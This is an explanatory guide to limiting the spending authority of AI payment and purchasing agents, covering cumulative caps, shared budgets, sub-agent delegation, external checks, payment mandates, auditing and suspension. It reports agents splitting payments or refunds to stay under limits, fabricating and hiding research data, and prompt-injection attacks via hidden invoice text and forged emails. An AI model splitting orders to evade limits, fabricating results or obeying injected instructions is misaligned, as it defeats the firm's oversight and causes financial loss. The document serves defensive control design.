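An AI agent gets no bonus, but it could split a purchase just to complete its task, without any wish to deceive. Suppose the laboratory company tells its agent to equip a new room by Friday, and the purchasing software rejects a $24,000 order as over the limit. An agent that can work around a missing file or a crashed website may treat this rejection the same way and try something else until an order goes through. Three orders for $8,000 each would complete the task, and each would comply with the limit in the agent's instructions.

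Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) found behavior close to payment splitting in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They asked agents for a $1,200 refund when the limit was $500. The agents should have passed the request to a person, but in nine of 60 runs they issued a partial refund within the limit. No refund above $500 went through. The researchers work for the company that makes the control they were testing, and the refunds were simulated. Still, a limit on each refund would not by itself stop an agent that had refunded $500 from paying the remaining $700 in two more steps.

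*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) is less closely related to purchasing but provides more evidence about why agents improvise. In one test, agents had to write a research report with the data missing. When their instructions forbade them to stop or report failure, they made up data and finished in 36 of 63 runs. Without those instructions, they did so in 35 of 63, but the share of runs in which they hid the fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. If purchasing agents behave similarly, telling them that they may stop won't prevent much improvising, but it may lead them to disclose it.

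### Speed and copies

Making a purchase takes a person some effort, and so does splitting one. If a buyer with a $1,000 limit has time to place only ten orders a day, the most they can spend alone is $10,000 a day. The schedule doesn't have to state that daily limit, because the buyer has no time to exceed it.

An agent with the same $1,000 limit can comply with the schedule on every order and still spend $360,000 an hour by placing a $1,000 order every ten seconds. Twenty such instances can spend $7.2 million an hour, an amount that would take the buyer nearly three years.

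A simple fault can waste money quickly when agents make payments. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) simulated payments by agents using data from live payment traffic. About a fifth of the payments failed, the agents retried 70% of those, and 65% of the retries paid twice because they carried a new reference number. On those figures, about 92 of every 1,000 payments would go out twice. A person who sees "payment failed" might make the same mistake, but probably would not repeat it as quickly.

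### Limiting the total

A schedule that lacks a cumulative limit can add one, as government purchase cards already do. According to GSA SmartPay, each card has a single-purchase limit and a monthly limit, and some also have a maximum number of transactions. Any purchase that exceeds either spending limit fails automatically at the till.

*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents, distinguishes rules that apply to a single transaction from rules that depend on what has happened before. An agent needs several history-based limits, because each one misses some kinds of overspending. With only a monthly cap, a faulty agent could spend the whole month's money in an hour, while a daily cap alone wouldn't catch payments to one supplier that slowly add up to too much.

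The invoice firm's agent, with its $10,000 limit, normally pays $1.91 million a month, or about $91,000 per working day. The firm could set these caps:

| What the cap covers | Amount | Problem it limits |
|---|---|---|
| All payments in any 24 hours | $200,000 | A faulty or hijacked agent |
| All payments in any 30 days | $2.3 million | Slow overspending |
| One supplier in any 30 days | 1.5 times its usual total | A bill divided into several invoices |
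| One purpose, such as cleaning, in a month | The budget for that purpose | One need divided among several suppliers |
| Number of payments in any hour | 60 | A loop of very small payments |

An agent that paid $9,999 every ten seconds would hit the daily cap in a little over three minutes. The firm could still lose nearly $200,000, but without the cap it could lose $3.6 million in an hour. Once the agent reaches a cap, a person must approve any further payments.

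The periods should roll forward continuously. If the daily cap resets at midnight, the agent can spend $200,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another $200,000 ten minutes later. The cap also has to allow for the firm's busiest legitimate day, perhaps at the end of the month, so the firm can set it at the highest daily total from the past year plus a margin. If that is more than the firm could afford to lose, it should set a lower cap and have someone available on busy days to approve the excess.

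### One budget for every copy

These caps must cover all instances together. If each of 20 instances has its own $200,000 daily cap, the firm has authorized $4 million a day. Giving each one $10,000 would bring the total back to $200,000, but one instance might run out by noon while another had barely started. A shared daily budget of $200,000 avoids this but is less reliable, because every payment has to wait if the program that tracks the budget is down.

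Sharing a budget also creates a timing problem. Suppose $8,000 is left for the day and two instances each want to pay $6,000. Both check the balance at the same moment, see enough to cover their own payment, and pay. The firm has now spent $4,000 more than it had budgeted, though each instance followed the rule. Two employees sharing a budget could make the same mistake, but instances that act many times a minute will make it far more often.

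The solution is to reserve the money before paying, and to check and reduce the balance in a single step that nothing can interrupt:

1. An instance asks the budget program for $6,000.
2. The program finds $8,000, sets $6,000 aside and leaves $2,000.
3. The other instance asks for $6,000, and the program refuses.
4. If the payment succeeds, the program records the $6,000 as spent. If the payment fails, the $6,000 goes back into the budget.

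*Provable Compliance* (2026) describes a procedure for a purchasing agent that may spend $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a month. For a $3,800 payment, the system reserves the amount, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card at check-in. It also issues an authorization that works only once, so the agent can't use it for another payment.

If the bank doesn't reply, the payment may still have gone through, and if the program releases the reserved money too early, the agent can spend it again. The program should therefore keep the money reserved until the bank confirms what happened. A retry must also carry the original payment's reference number, so that the bank can recognize the two as one payment.

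### Counting related orders as one

A daily cap of $200,000 would not stop the three orders for parts of a $24,000 microscope. To stop them, the software has to add related orders together and compare the total with the $10,000 approval limit.

The simplest rule is to add up all orders to one supplier within, say, seven days. This catches the split purchase of the microscope if all the parts come from one supplier. To catch parts bought from three suppliers, the company can number each internal request and require the agent to put that number on every order for it. The stand, the lenses and the camera then all count toward the total for request 4417, whoever sells them. If the agent's task is to equip a whole room, the company has to decide whether to number the room as one request or several.

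Such a rule also stops some innocent orders. For example, it would combine the Army buyer's Monday and Wednesday purchases, which the Army allows. But the Army has to decide whether someone broke a rule, while the company only has to decide whether a person should review the orders. Sending an innocent pair of orders to a manager costs the company one review, which is $15 at the invoice firm.

In one way, splitting is easier to prove against an agent than against an employee. An investigator can seldom show what a buyer knew when placing an order, but the company can keep every instruction the agent received and every plan it wrote. Srivastava and Paul tested two automated checkers on a sentence in which an agent planned to split a payment into three to stay under its limit. A widely used security scanner, designed to detect attempts to manipulate a model, scored the sentence 0, while a language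 model acting as a judge scored it 0.95 out of 1. On the full test, the judge caught only about half of the sessions with planned evasion and wrongly flagged 13% of the honest ones. An agent may also split an order without writing down a plan, so the written record helps an investigator but can't replace adding up the orders.

### Limiting attempts

The loan officers could try as often as they liked, and repeated attempts can defeat even a fairly good check. Suppose an AI checker misses 20% of wrong invoices, and its mistakes on separate attempts are unrelated. The chance that a wrong invoice passes within *n* attempts is

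1 − 0.8^*n*.

If a checker has a 20% chance of wrongly approving an invoice, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves the invoice at least once rises to 49% over three attempts and 89% over ten. In practice a checker's mistakes on the same invoice will be related, so the chance will rise more slowly. But if the agent changes the description each time, it may happen to find wording that the checker wrongly approves.

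The firm could allow one correction, since agents and suppliers make honest errors, and send the invoice to a person after the next refusal. It has to count refusals by invoice, because if it counted them by agent instance, a new instance or a restarted agent could start again from zero.

The changes made between attempts matter as much as the number of attempts. At the bank, loans were more likely to default when officers had reduced the applicant's recorded debts or costs, which they could do by leaving items out, and when the attempts had followed one another quickly. After a refusal, the invoice firm could require a new document to support any change to the amount, the quantity delivered or the purpose. A corrected delivery note from the warehouse would be a good reason for another attempt, but the agent's own decision to relabel "equipment" as "supplies" would not.

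The firm should also keep a record of every attempt and show the full record to the person who decides. A manager who sees debts entered as €23,000, €10,000, €19,000 and €10,000 again will ask why the figure kept changing, which a manager who sees only the final €10,000 would not know to ask.

### When an agent delegates to other agents

An agent with a large task can start other agents, called sub-agents, and give each part of the work. The company may not know how many sub-agents there are.

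The law has long restricted this among people. An old maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, holds that a delegate may not delegate. A buyer chosen for good judgment shouldn't be able to hand the decision to someone else. The rule doesn't apply if the principal agrees, which is how some officials at NC State hold the chancellor's authority secondhand. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

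The reason behind the maxim applies to AI agents too. A company may have tested its agent on 3,000 invoices, but a sub-agent could run on a cheaper model that nobody has tested. A sensible default is to bar an agent from creating sub-agents that can spend money unless its row in the schedule allows it. If the row allows it, each sub-agent's budget should come out of its parent's.

Suppose the laboratory company gives a coordinating agent $40,000 to equip the new room, with a limit of $10,000 per order. The coordinator starts three sub-agents, and the one for instruments starts two more.

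| Agent | Created by | Receives | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The company | $40,000 | $35,000 | $5,000 |
| Glassware | Coordinator | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Chemicals | Coordinator | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Instruments | Coordinator | $15,000 | $13,000 | $2,000 |
| Balances | Instruments | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Centrifuges | Instruments | $7,000 | $0 | $7,000 |

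The amounts in the last column add up to $40,000, so the six agents together can't spend more than the company gave the coordinator. If each sub-agent had inherited the coordinator's authority, the six could have spent $240,000.

If the right centrifuge costs $9,000, the centrifuge agent is $2,000 short and can ask the instruments agent, which has exactly $2,000 left. For a $9,500 centrifuge, the instruments agent would need another $500 from the coordinator. A $10,500 centrifuge would need a person's approval even if the tree had plenty of money, because it exceeds the limit per order. When the glassware agent finishes with $2,500 unspent, that money returns to the coordinator.

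*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system in which a sub-agent's budget can't exceed its parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the sub-agent too. Muruaga proves that a hijacked sub-agent can never reach more than its parent could. The proof compares each agent only with the one above it, so when a parent has several sub-agents, the system also needs a rule that their budgets add up to no more than the parent's. Otherwise two sub-agents could each spend the parent's last $15,000.

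The system's guarantees also apply only within one session. An agent that could start a new session with another $40,000 would get around them, so all sessions should draw on one budget that belongs to the accountable owner. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) limits chains of delegation to five levels and keeps the budget records where the agents can't change them.

Even a perfect budget tree doesn't prevent split purchases. The balance agent and the centrifuge agent could each pay $5,500 toward an $11,000 freezer, and both payments would fit their budgets. The rule for related orders therefore has to cover the whole tree, which is easier if the sub-agents choose the goods and a single program places the orders. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends a similar arrangement for payments, in which a bookkeeping agent can request a transfer but only a banking agent can make one.

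### What still gets through

Any rule for related orders depends on something the orders share, such as a supplier, a request number or a purpose. If two departments each ask for half of the same machine, under different request numbers and from different suppliers, the software cannot connect the orders. A supplier that has guessed the $10,000 limit can also split a $27,000 job into three invoices, and if it spreads them over three months, they may stay under the monthly cap for that supplier.

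Srivastava and Paul tested their own detectors, set to flag no more than about 10% of honest sessions. The detectors flagged 90% of the sessions with a payment over the agent's limit, but only 53% of those with split payments. They flagged none of the sessions in which the split payments rotated among different recipients. They flagged only 3% of the sessions in which a genuine supplier charged 15% to 70% too much, because honest prices also rose as much as 110% above the quoted price. Each figure comes from about 30 simulated sessions, so the true rate for split payments could easily be 40% or 65%.

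Some payments are too small to justify human review. The median payment in their data was $0.007, and they estimate that having a person review one would cost 143 times as much. For these, the company has to rely on the cumulative limit and accept that it may lose some money within that limit.

Most of the American officials in Carril's study seem to have bought something smaller, which no rule forbids. The laboratory's agent might order a $9,800 centrifuge that holds too few tubes because the $12,000 model would need approval. It is a single, honest order within the limit, so the accountable owner will discover the problem only by asking the laboratory whether it got what it needed.

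## Enforcing, auditing and withdrawing a limit

Caps and counting rules protect the invoice firm only if something applies them to every payment. The firm can tell the holder of a limit to obey it, or build the payment system to reject any payment above the limit.

Delegation schedules for people rely heavily on telling them their limits. A head of purchasing with a $50,000 limit can usually still sign a $60,000 contract, and the company finds out when the bill arrives. But if someone tries to exceed the limit on a government purchase card, the card is declined at the till. Some limits only appear to be enforced by the system. A charity may print "two signatures required" on its checks, but many American banks state in their account agreements that they have no duty to enforce such a rule.

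### Why an instruction in the prompt is the weaker kind

A company can write "never pay more than $10,000 without approval" in an agent's prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. A good model will nearly always comply. If it overlooks the rule once in every 1,000 invoices above the limit, the invoice firm, which gets 150 of those a month, would pay one without approval about every seven months. The firm might accept that if the lapses were random, but a fraudster can try to cause one.

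The model receives both the firm's rule and the supplier's invoice as text, and has to determine which to follow. An invoice might include, in white letters on a white background, a claim that the finance director has approved it. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that instructions in a prompt can't reliably prevent such attacks once an agent has powerful tools. They want fixed rules outside the model to limit what it can do.

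Even an instance that tries to obey a cumulative limit, such as a shared daily cap, can exceed it if it doesn't have an up-to-the-minute total of what the other 19 instances have spent.

In the draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to platforms on which a bank's staff build their own agents. The group, which includes a former acting head of the US national bank regulator, writes that forbidden kinds of action should be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy".

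In *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) compared three designs in a prototype, using 36 simulated attacks they wrote, nine kinds in each of four areas of finance. The first design gave the agent direct access to the payment system, and all 36 attacks succeeded. The second checked each payment once, in the software that runs the agent, and 20 attacks succeeded. The third used an independent check outside the agent and verified its decision again at the point of payment, and no attacks succeeded. All three designs accepted the eight legitimate requests.

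The tests didn't use a language model, so these figures don't show how often a prompt fails in practice. The researchers also wrote the attacks and the defense, and a mandatory check will stop whatever it tests for. The attacks that got past the second design are more useful to examine. That design caught payments that were too large or lacked approval, but 20 attacks succeeded. In 12 of them, someone changed the recipient or route after the check or reused an old approval. The other eight used hidden instructions or outdated rules.

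The limit should also appear in the prompt. An agent with the limit in its prompt can send a $24,000 invoice straight to the finance manager, without first proposing a payment that will fail. The prompt is the only place for rules that ordinary software can't test, such as one about payments that might embarrass the firm.

### One payment through an external check

Suppose the agent tries to pay a packaging supplier's invoice for $6,400. The agent has no bank password. Only a separate program, called the check, can authorize a payment.

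1. Proposal: the agent fills in a form with the payee, account number, amount, currency and invoice number. It can give its reasons in a separate box, which has no effect on the decision.
2. Identity: the check confirms which instance sent the form, that the agent is on the firm's register, and that nobody has suspended it.
3. Limit: the check reads the agent's row in the current schedule. The amount is below $10,000, the details match the firm's records, and no reserved matter applies.
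4. Remaining budget: of the $200,000 daily cap, $31,000 is left. The check reserves $6,400 of it.
5. Approvals: this payment needs none. If it were for $24,000, the check would look for the finance manager's approval of this exact payment and hold the money until it found one.
6. Execution: the check issues a permit for this payee, account and amount, which works once and expires after five minutes. The software that connects to the bank compares the payment with the permit and sends the money.
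7. Record: the check logs the form, the rules it applied and the result, and adds the bank's confirmation when it arrives.

The permit deals with the 12 attacks that involved a late change or a reused approval. If someone alters the account number after step 5, the payment no longer matches its permit. Each permit also works only once. Gong and colleagues would keep the agent's explanation to diagnose faults, but treat only the check's record as the reason for a decision.

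If the check that enforces the agent's limit breaks down, payments should stop. The firm should therefore agree in advance on a manual way to make payments, with named approvers. Otherwise, someone may bypass the limit to pay wages on time, for example by giving the agent the bank password.

Checking an agent's purchases at the bank is too late, because the company may already owe the money. The limit has to be checked before the agent places an order, checks out online or sends a message accepting an offer. The laboratory company could do this by letting its agent draft orders and having a separate program check and send them.

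### Singapore's runtime framework

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework for such checks on July 3, 2026. The white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), was a joint project with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. "Runtime" means while the agent is working, as opposed to before launch or afterwards.

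SAFR is not regulatory guidance and, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), doesn't anticipate what future guidance will require. But MAS told Singapore's parliament in August that the broader AI risk guidelines it was still finalizing would cover agents.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the framework's four parts. The first matches each proposed action to a registered agent. The second stores rules drawn from law, the institution's policies and customers' instructions. The third compares the action with those rules and decides what happens to it. The fourth is a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The decision has four possible outcomes, which could apply to the invoice firm as follows.

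| Outcome | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The payment goes out | A $6,400 invoice that matches an order and a delivery |
| Observe | The payment goes out with a flag for later review | A $900 invoice that arrives two weeks earlier than usual |
| Escalate | The payment waits for a person | A $24,000 invoice from a new supplier |
| Deny | The payment fails | Any request from a suspended agent |

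SAFR leaves each institution to set its own thresholds. According to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), it names five factors to weigh: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. These factors cover more than a spending limit does, and they overlap with the reserved matters in a schedule. But a firm that marks most doubtful payments "observe" has no limit on them, because the money has gone by the time anyone reads the flag.

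Fintech News Singapore reports that institutions can build the checkpoint in two ways. The agent can produce a record for the checkpoint before each action, or a gateway can intercept the requests the agent sends to other systems. The gateway seems safer for payments because it also intercepts those the agent doesn't record, provided the agent has no other route to the bank. However, the gateway may have less information about the reason for a payment.

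Boksic reports that the white paper acknowledges a related weakness: a hijacked agent can submit a false but consistent account of what it did. Boksic proposes keeping an independent record of the agent's requests. Treblle, the company behind the article, sells software that makes such records, but the argument holds whoever supplies the software.

Mastercard, Visa, OCBC and others contributed examples of SAFR in use in areas such as payments and wealth management. These examples show that the design fits real work, but not that it reduces losses.

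### Limits that travel with a payment

SAFR puts the check inside the institution that runs the agent. Payment standards let the seller and the payment companies check the limit too. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a supplier can check signed statements called mandates. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, explains that a mandate starts open, with the buyer's constraints, and closes when the agent has a final order at an exact price.

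The laboratory company could sign an open mandate to buy one centrifuge from any of three suppliers for at most $10,000. When the agent chooses a $9,200 model, it signs a closed mandate for that order. The verifying parties then check the closed mandate against every constraint in the open one. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the possible constraints, including an amount range, a total budget, permitted payees, permitted payment methods and conditions for reusing the mandate.

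A total budget is harder to verify than a single price. If an agent with a $10,000 budget sends a $6,000 order to each of two suppliers, both suppliers will find their order within the mandate. One party, such as the card issuer, therefore has to keep the running total. AP2 doesn't move money itself, as the payments company Eco points out, so a bank or card network still has to refuse a payment that exceeds the budget.

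Visa and Mastercard have processed payments started by agents since December 2025, according to *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from GLEIF, the foundation that runs a global system of company identifiers. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which the company planned to build into its agent payment service, lets a user either confirm the final purchase or permit the agent to choose within constraints. The project's description on Ecosyste.ms gives an example of such constraints: a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop.

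A mandate contains only the limits that the buying company puts in it, and the supplier may be able to read them. The company's own check can apply rules that the company would rather not reveal, such as the most it is willing to pay. A company whose agent buys from strangers therefore has a use for both a mandate and its own check.

### Alerts and hard caps

A "budget" in a company's software is often only an alert. Google warns in its cloud documentation that setting a budget doesn't automatically cap spending. Microsoft says that when an Azure cloud customer exceeds a budget, Azure sends notifications but keeps the customer's resources running. Amazon lets cloud customers attach actions to a budget, such as stopping certain servers, but it updates the billing data behind the budget only a few times a day.

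An automatic shutdown that relies on delayed billing data isn't a hard cap. If an agent rents $2,000 of computing an hour and the data is eight hours old, the agent can spend $16,000 before the first charge appears. The surest way to find out what a spending setting does is to set it to $50 and try to spend $60.

Offices have long used petty cash boxes to put a hard cap on spending without software. A box holds a fixed sum, say $200, and the cashier refills it only in exchange for receipts. Similarly, the invoice firm could give its agent a separate bank account with no overdraft and top it up to $200,000 each morning. Even if every other check failed, the agent couldn't spend more than the balance. But on a busy day, legitimate payments will fail until someone adds money.

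### False figures at Société Générale

A hard cap can still fail if it is checked against the wrong number. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced a loss of €4.9 billion on the trades of Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader. His desk was supposed to keep its net position (purchases minus sales) small by holding investments that largely offset each other. The limit for the entire desk was €125 million. By mid-January, Kerviel had bet about €49 billion on European share indexes, more than the bank's market value.

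Kerviel hid the bets by recording fictitious trades. If a trader buys €1 billion of index futures and records a fictitious sale of the same size, the recorded net position is zero, and software that compares the net position with a limit detects no breach. Kerviel had worked in the bank's back and middle offices and knew the controls. He tended to cancel the fictitious trades before anyone had to confirm or settle them, and then enter new ones. The bank's inquiry counted more than 70 warnings, most of which staff dropped after accepting an explanation. Kerviel has always maintained that his superiors knew.

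Lowering the desk's limit to €50 million would have changed nothing, since the recorded position was close to zero. The bank needed figures that Kerviel couldn't alter, such as confirmations from the other side of each trade. Likewise, an AI agent under a limit must not control the figures used to check whether it is within that limit.

| Figure | Unsafe source | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid today | The agent's own tally | The check's reservations and the bank's confirmations |
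| Refunds | An entry by the agent | Money that has reached the account |
| Delivery | A note that the agent uploads | The warehouse's own record |
| Purpose | The agent's description | The number of the internal request |

Refunds are the closest parallel to the fictitious trades. If the daily cap applies to payments minus refunds, an agent that wrongly records a $9,000 refund can spend another $9,000, and it can do so repeatedly. It may do this without intending fraud, for example by mistaking a supplier's promise of a refund for the refund itself. The safest cap counts all payments and ignores refunds.

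### When the approver or the agent is deceived

Accurate figures don't help when somebody with valid authority believes a lie. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call and recognized the finance chief and other colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes (AI-generated imitations). The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five bank accounts.

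The employee made the transfers, so no one had to steal a password, and an identity check would have confirmed that the right person was at the keyboard. A limit can reduce the damage in such a case. The transfers averaged about $1.7 million, so a cap of $2 million a day on payments to new accounts would have let one average transfer through and held the next for review by a second person, who hadn't been on the call.

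AI agents are open to a similar trick through the text they read. An attacker might forge an email in a supplier's thread saying that the finance director wants an invoice paid early. The agent would then propose the payment under its own valid identity, and the external check would approve it if the amount, payee and documents passed. Urgency and rank don't change the result of the check, which is one advantage it has over a frightened employee.

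In both cases the limit caps the loss but doesn't prevent it. If a fraudster controls what the agent proposes and satisfies the other rules, the most the firm can lose is roughly its daily cap multiplied by the number of days before someone notices. At $200,000 a day, that comes to $1.4 million in a week, and the 30-day cap limits the total to $2.3 million. If the firm usually notices after four days, cutting that to two halves the worst case without lowering any limit.

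### Testing the limit and checking the log

Before the agent pays a real invoice, the firm should try to break the agent's limits. The tester could propose a payment of $10,000.01, or send two $9,000 payments at the same instant when only $12,000 is left. An invoice for 9,000 Kuwaiti dinars, which is close to $30,000, tests whether the check converts currencies. Other tests could use an expired permit or an account number with one wrong digit.

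Hsu and colleagues propose writing claims about an agent so that tests like these can disprove them. A claim fails if a bank's documents describe a control that the running software lacks. Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence: the institution's own statement, tests in its own environment, and the same tests run by an independent assessor. A firm can run such tests on an agent thousands of times, whereas employees would soon object to repeated attempts to make them overspend.

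The firm can check far more of the agent's decisions than of a person's. Auditors usually test human approvals by sampling, commonly 25 to 60 items for a control that operates many times a day. With a complete log, a second program can test all 1,850 of the agent's monthly payments against the rules. In the prototype by Gong and colleagues, the design with an external check recorded enough to reconstruct all 48 of its decisions, while the other two designs didn't record enough to reconstruct any.

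A log of the check's decisions doesn't include payments that bypassed the check. The firm should compare the log with the bank statement every day and treat any payment that appears only on the statement as an emergency.

People still have to sample the approved payments, because a program can confirm that an invoice met the rules without knowing whether the firm needed the goods. Auditors often give every dollar an equal chance of selection, so that large items come up more often. The agent's payments total $1.91 million a month. If the firm counts through those dollars and selects the payment containing every 38,200th one, it makes 50 selections. A $9,000 invoice then has a 24% chance of being selected, and a $400 invoice about 1%.

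At ten minutes per invoice, checking the sample takes a little over eight hours. The chance of selecting at least one fully bad invoice is about 92% if such invoices account for 5% of the money, but only about 40% if they account for 1%. A month with no bad invoices in the sample is therefore weak evidence, and the firm should look at several months together.

The firm should review exceptions separately, including refusals, emergency approvals, cases where a person overruled the check, and payments for goods that never arrived. Forty refusals for the same supplier may point to an attack or a badly written rule. When Gong and colleagues simulated four services that were paid for but never delivered, the two weaker designs marked all four transactions complete because the payment had gone through. The third design kept them open and recorded how old each one was and who had the authority to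 write it off.

### Changing and withdrawing authority

Anyone who can raise a limit can in effect authorize the payments it would allow, so raising it should need at least as much approval as those payments. The head of purchasing, who benefits when the agent buys faster, could request an increase but not approve it. A one-day delay before an increase takes effect would also give others time to object. Gong and colleagues note that such safeguards prove that the right people approved a change, but not that it was wise.

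Lowering a limit should be much easier than raising one. Any finance manager, and perhaps the night security desk, should be able to suspend the agent without a second person's approval, because a mistaken suspension would only make some invoices go out late. JPMorgan Chase lists circuit breakers among its planned controls for agents. One could suspend the invoice agent automatically after, say, ten refusals in an hour.

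Authority can also end without anyone acting. The agent's row in the schedule expires, as the staged grants do, and each payment permit expires within minutes. Eco reports that AP2's specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. Hsu and colleagues propose ending an assurance about an agent on a set date or after a material change, whichever comes first. If a platform's controls fail, the assurances for all the agents running on it lapse together.

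Withdrawing a person's authority is slow. When a buyer resigns, the company has to cancel the card, close the logins and tell the bank. It should also tell suppliers, because apparent authority can legally outlast the job. An agent that depends on an external check is much easier to stop, since one entry in the register blocks the next proposal from every instance. Each minute of delay in making that entry would let the 20 instances in the earlier example spend another $120,000.

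The entry won't cancel everything, so the firm also has to cancel unused permits, scheduled payments, and the authority of any sub-agents. Credentials that other companies accept are harder to withdraw. Ibrahim and Li note that the contents of a common type of access token stay fixed once it is issued. GLEIF expects companies to issue and revoke agents' credentials frequently, sometimes "on the fly", and warns that this may be difficult where each step depends on an outside issuer. A bank or supplier may keep accepting a credential until it learns that the credential is void.

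Stopping an agent abruptly can leave work half done, such as a payment that the bank has made but the firm hasn't recorded, so the firm should practice. Twice a year, on a quiet afternoon, the accountable owner could suspend the agent without warning the rest of the staff, time how long it takes every instance to stop making payments, and have someone finish the open invoices by hand.

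## A complete schedule for an invoice-paying agent, tested on six cases

The invoice firm's schedule below is an illustration. Its amounts suit this firm's 2,000 invoices a month, and another firm shouldn't copy them. The agent is new, so it starts with a $1,000 limit. The firm can consider raising it to $10,000 once the agent has a track record.

| Row | What it covers | Limit | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
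| 1 | An invoice from an existing supplier that matches an order and a delivery record | Up to $1,000 | The agent alone |
| 2 | All row 1 payments to one supplier | $2,000 in any 24 hours | The agent up to the cap, a manager beyond it |
| 3 | All row 1 payments by all instances | $40,000 in any 24 hours | The agent up to the cap, the controller beyond it |
| 4 | Any other invoice | Up to $10,000 | One manager |
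| 5 | | $10,000 to $50,000 | The controller |
| 6 | | Over $50,000 | The controller and the finance chief together |
| 7 | The first invoice from a new supplier | Any amount | As in rows 4 to 6 |
| 8 | A change to a supplier's bank details | Any amount | The controller, after a manager phones the supplier |
| 9 | Terms that run for more than a year | Any amount | As in rows 4 to 6, for the total commitment |
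| 10 | Raising the agent's limits or loosening any other row | Any amount | The controller and the finance chief together |

If two rows apply, the stricter one takes precedence. The accounts payable manager is the accountable owner, and any manager can suspend the agent. A request that gets no answer within two working days goes to a deputy with the same limit, and the payment stays on hold until someone decides. A program outside the agent enforces all of this. The agent's authority expires after six months unless the firm renews it.

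The agent may not create sub-agents that can pay. If the firm ever allows them, their payments should count toward row 3. The firm should also copy the rule in Wang's design that requests for review always go to a person, so a parent agent can't approve its own sub-agent's request.

### An ordinary month

Each month the firm gets 1,400 invoices under $1,000, worth $560,000 in total. Over 21 working days, that averages 67 invoices and about $26,700 a day, so the $40,000 daily cap allows for a day 50% busier than average. If the last day of the month brings twice the usual load, about 33 invoices won't fit under the cap. Most of them can wait a day, because few invoices are due that soon.

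The $2,000 cap will sometimes stop payments to honest suppliers too. If a courier company sends eight bills for $300 at once, the agent pays six and a manager has to look at the other two.

Rows 4 to 6 require 620 human approvals a month: 450 by managers, 130 by the controller alone, and two for each of the 20 largest invoices. At ten minutes each, these approvals take about 103 hours and cost $9,300. If the firm gets 60 new suppliers a month and 70% of their first invoices are under $1,000, row 7 adds 42 approvals. If 5% of small invoices don't match an order and a delivery, they add about 70 more.

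Row 1 lets money go out without a person examining the invoice, which the US government has also done for decades. According to GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), agencies began examining only samples of small invoices in the 1960s to save money. The Defense Department's *Financial Management Regulation* (2022) required officials to examine every payment above $2,500 in advance but let them sample smaller ones. Officials who certify payments are personally liable for improper ones, but they generally don't have to repay a wrong payment that wasn't in the sample if they used approved sampling and try diligently to recover the money. The firm could give its accountable owner similar protection.

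GAO considers sampling worthwhile if the cost of examining the sample, plus the expected losses on the other invoices, is less than the cost of examining every invoice. At $15 a review, examining all 1,400 small invoices would cost the firm $21,000 a month, and examining a sample of 50 would cost $750. So sampling is cheaper unless the firm loses more than $20,250 a month on small invoices, or 3.6% of their value. The true break-even point is higher, because people who examine every invoice also miss errors.

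### Six invoices

| Case | Deciding row | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A routine $400 invoice | 1 | The agent pays it |
| A $60,000 invoice that matches its order | 6 | It waits for the controller and the finance chief |
| A $900 invoice with new bank details | 8 | It waits until a manager has phoned the supplier and the controller has approved the change |
| Ten $950 invoices from one supplier in a day | 2 | The agent pays two and holds eight |
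| An $800 monthly subscription, fixed for 36 months | 9 | It goes to the controller, because the commitment is $28,800 |
| A false $700 invoice that matches every field | 1 | The agent pays it |

The $60,000 invoice needs approval from two people even though the order and delivery record match, because a match makes a mistake less likely but doesn't reduce the amount that could be lost. In *Provable Compliance*, two approvals count only if they refer to the same digest, a code calculated from the payment's details, so the controller has to approve again if those details change.

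The amount, supplier and order on the $900 invoice all satisfy row 1. Only the account number differs from the one on file.

Each of the ten $950 invoices would also pass row 1, but row 2 stops the agent after two because the third would bring the supplier's total to $2,850. The manager should see all ten together. Their $9,500 total is within a manager's limit, but an eleventh invoice would raise it to $10,450 and send the group to the controller. If five suppliers had sent two invoices each, row 2 would have stopped none of them.

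The subscription is the easiest case to get wrong, because the agent sees only one month's bill, for $800. The program needs the length of the contract to apply row 9, so whoever enters an order has to record it. The row is most useful before anyone signs, since holding the first bill may not cancel the contract. Once the controller has approved the contract, the agent can pay the remaining monthly bills under row 1.

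The false $700 invoice passes because nothing in the records looks wrong. Perhaps an employee created the order and the delivery note for a friend's company that was already on the supplier list. A manager comparing the same three documents would probably have approved it too.

### The most the firm could lose in a day

One dishonest supplier can get two false $700 invoices past the agent in a day, since a third would bring the total to $2,100. With two invoices for exactly $1,000, it can get $2,000. Twenty suppliers doing the same would take $40,000, which is the most the firm can lose in any 24 hours on payments the agent makes alone.

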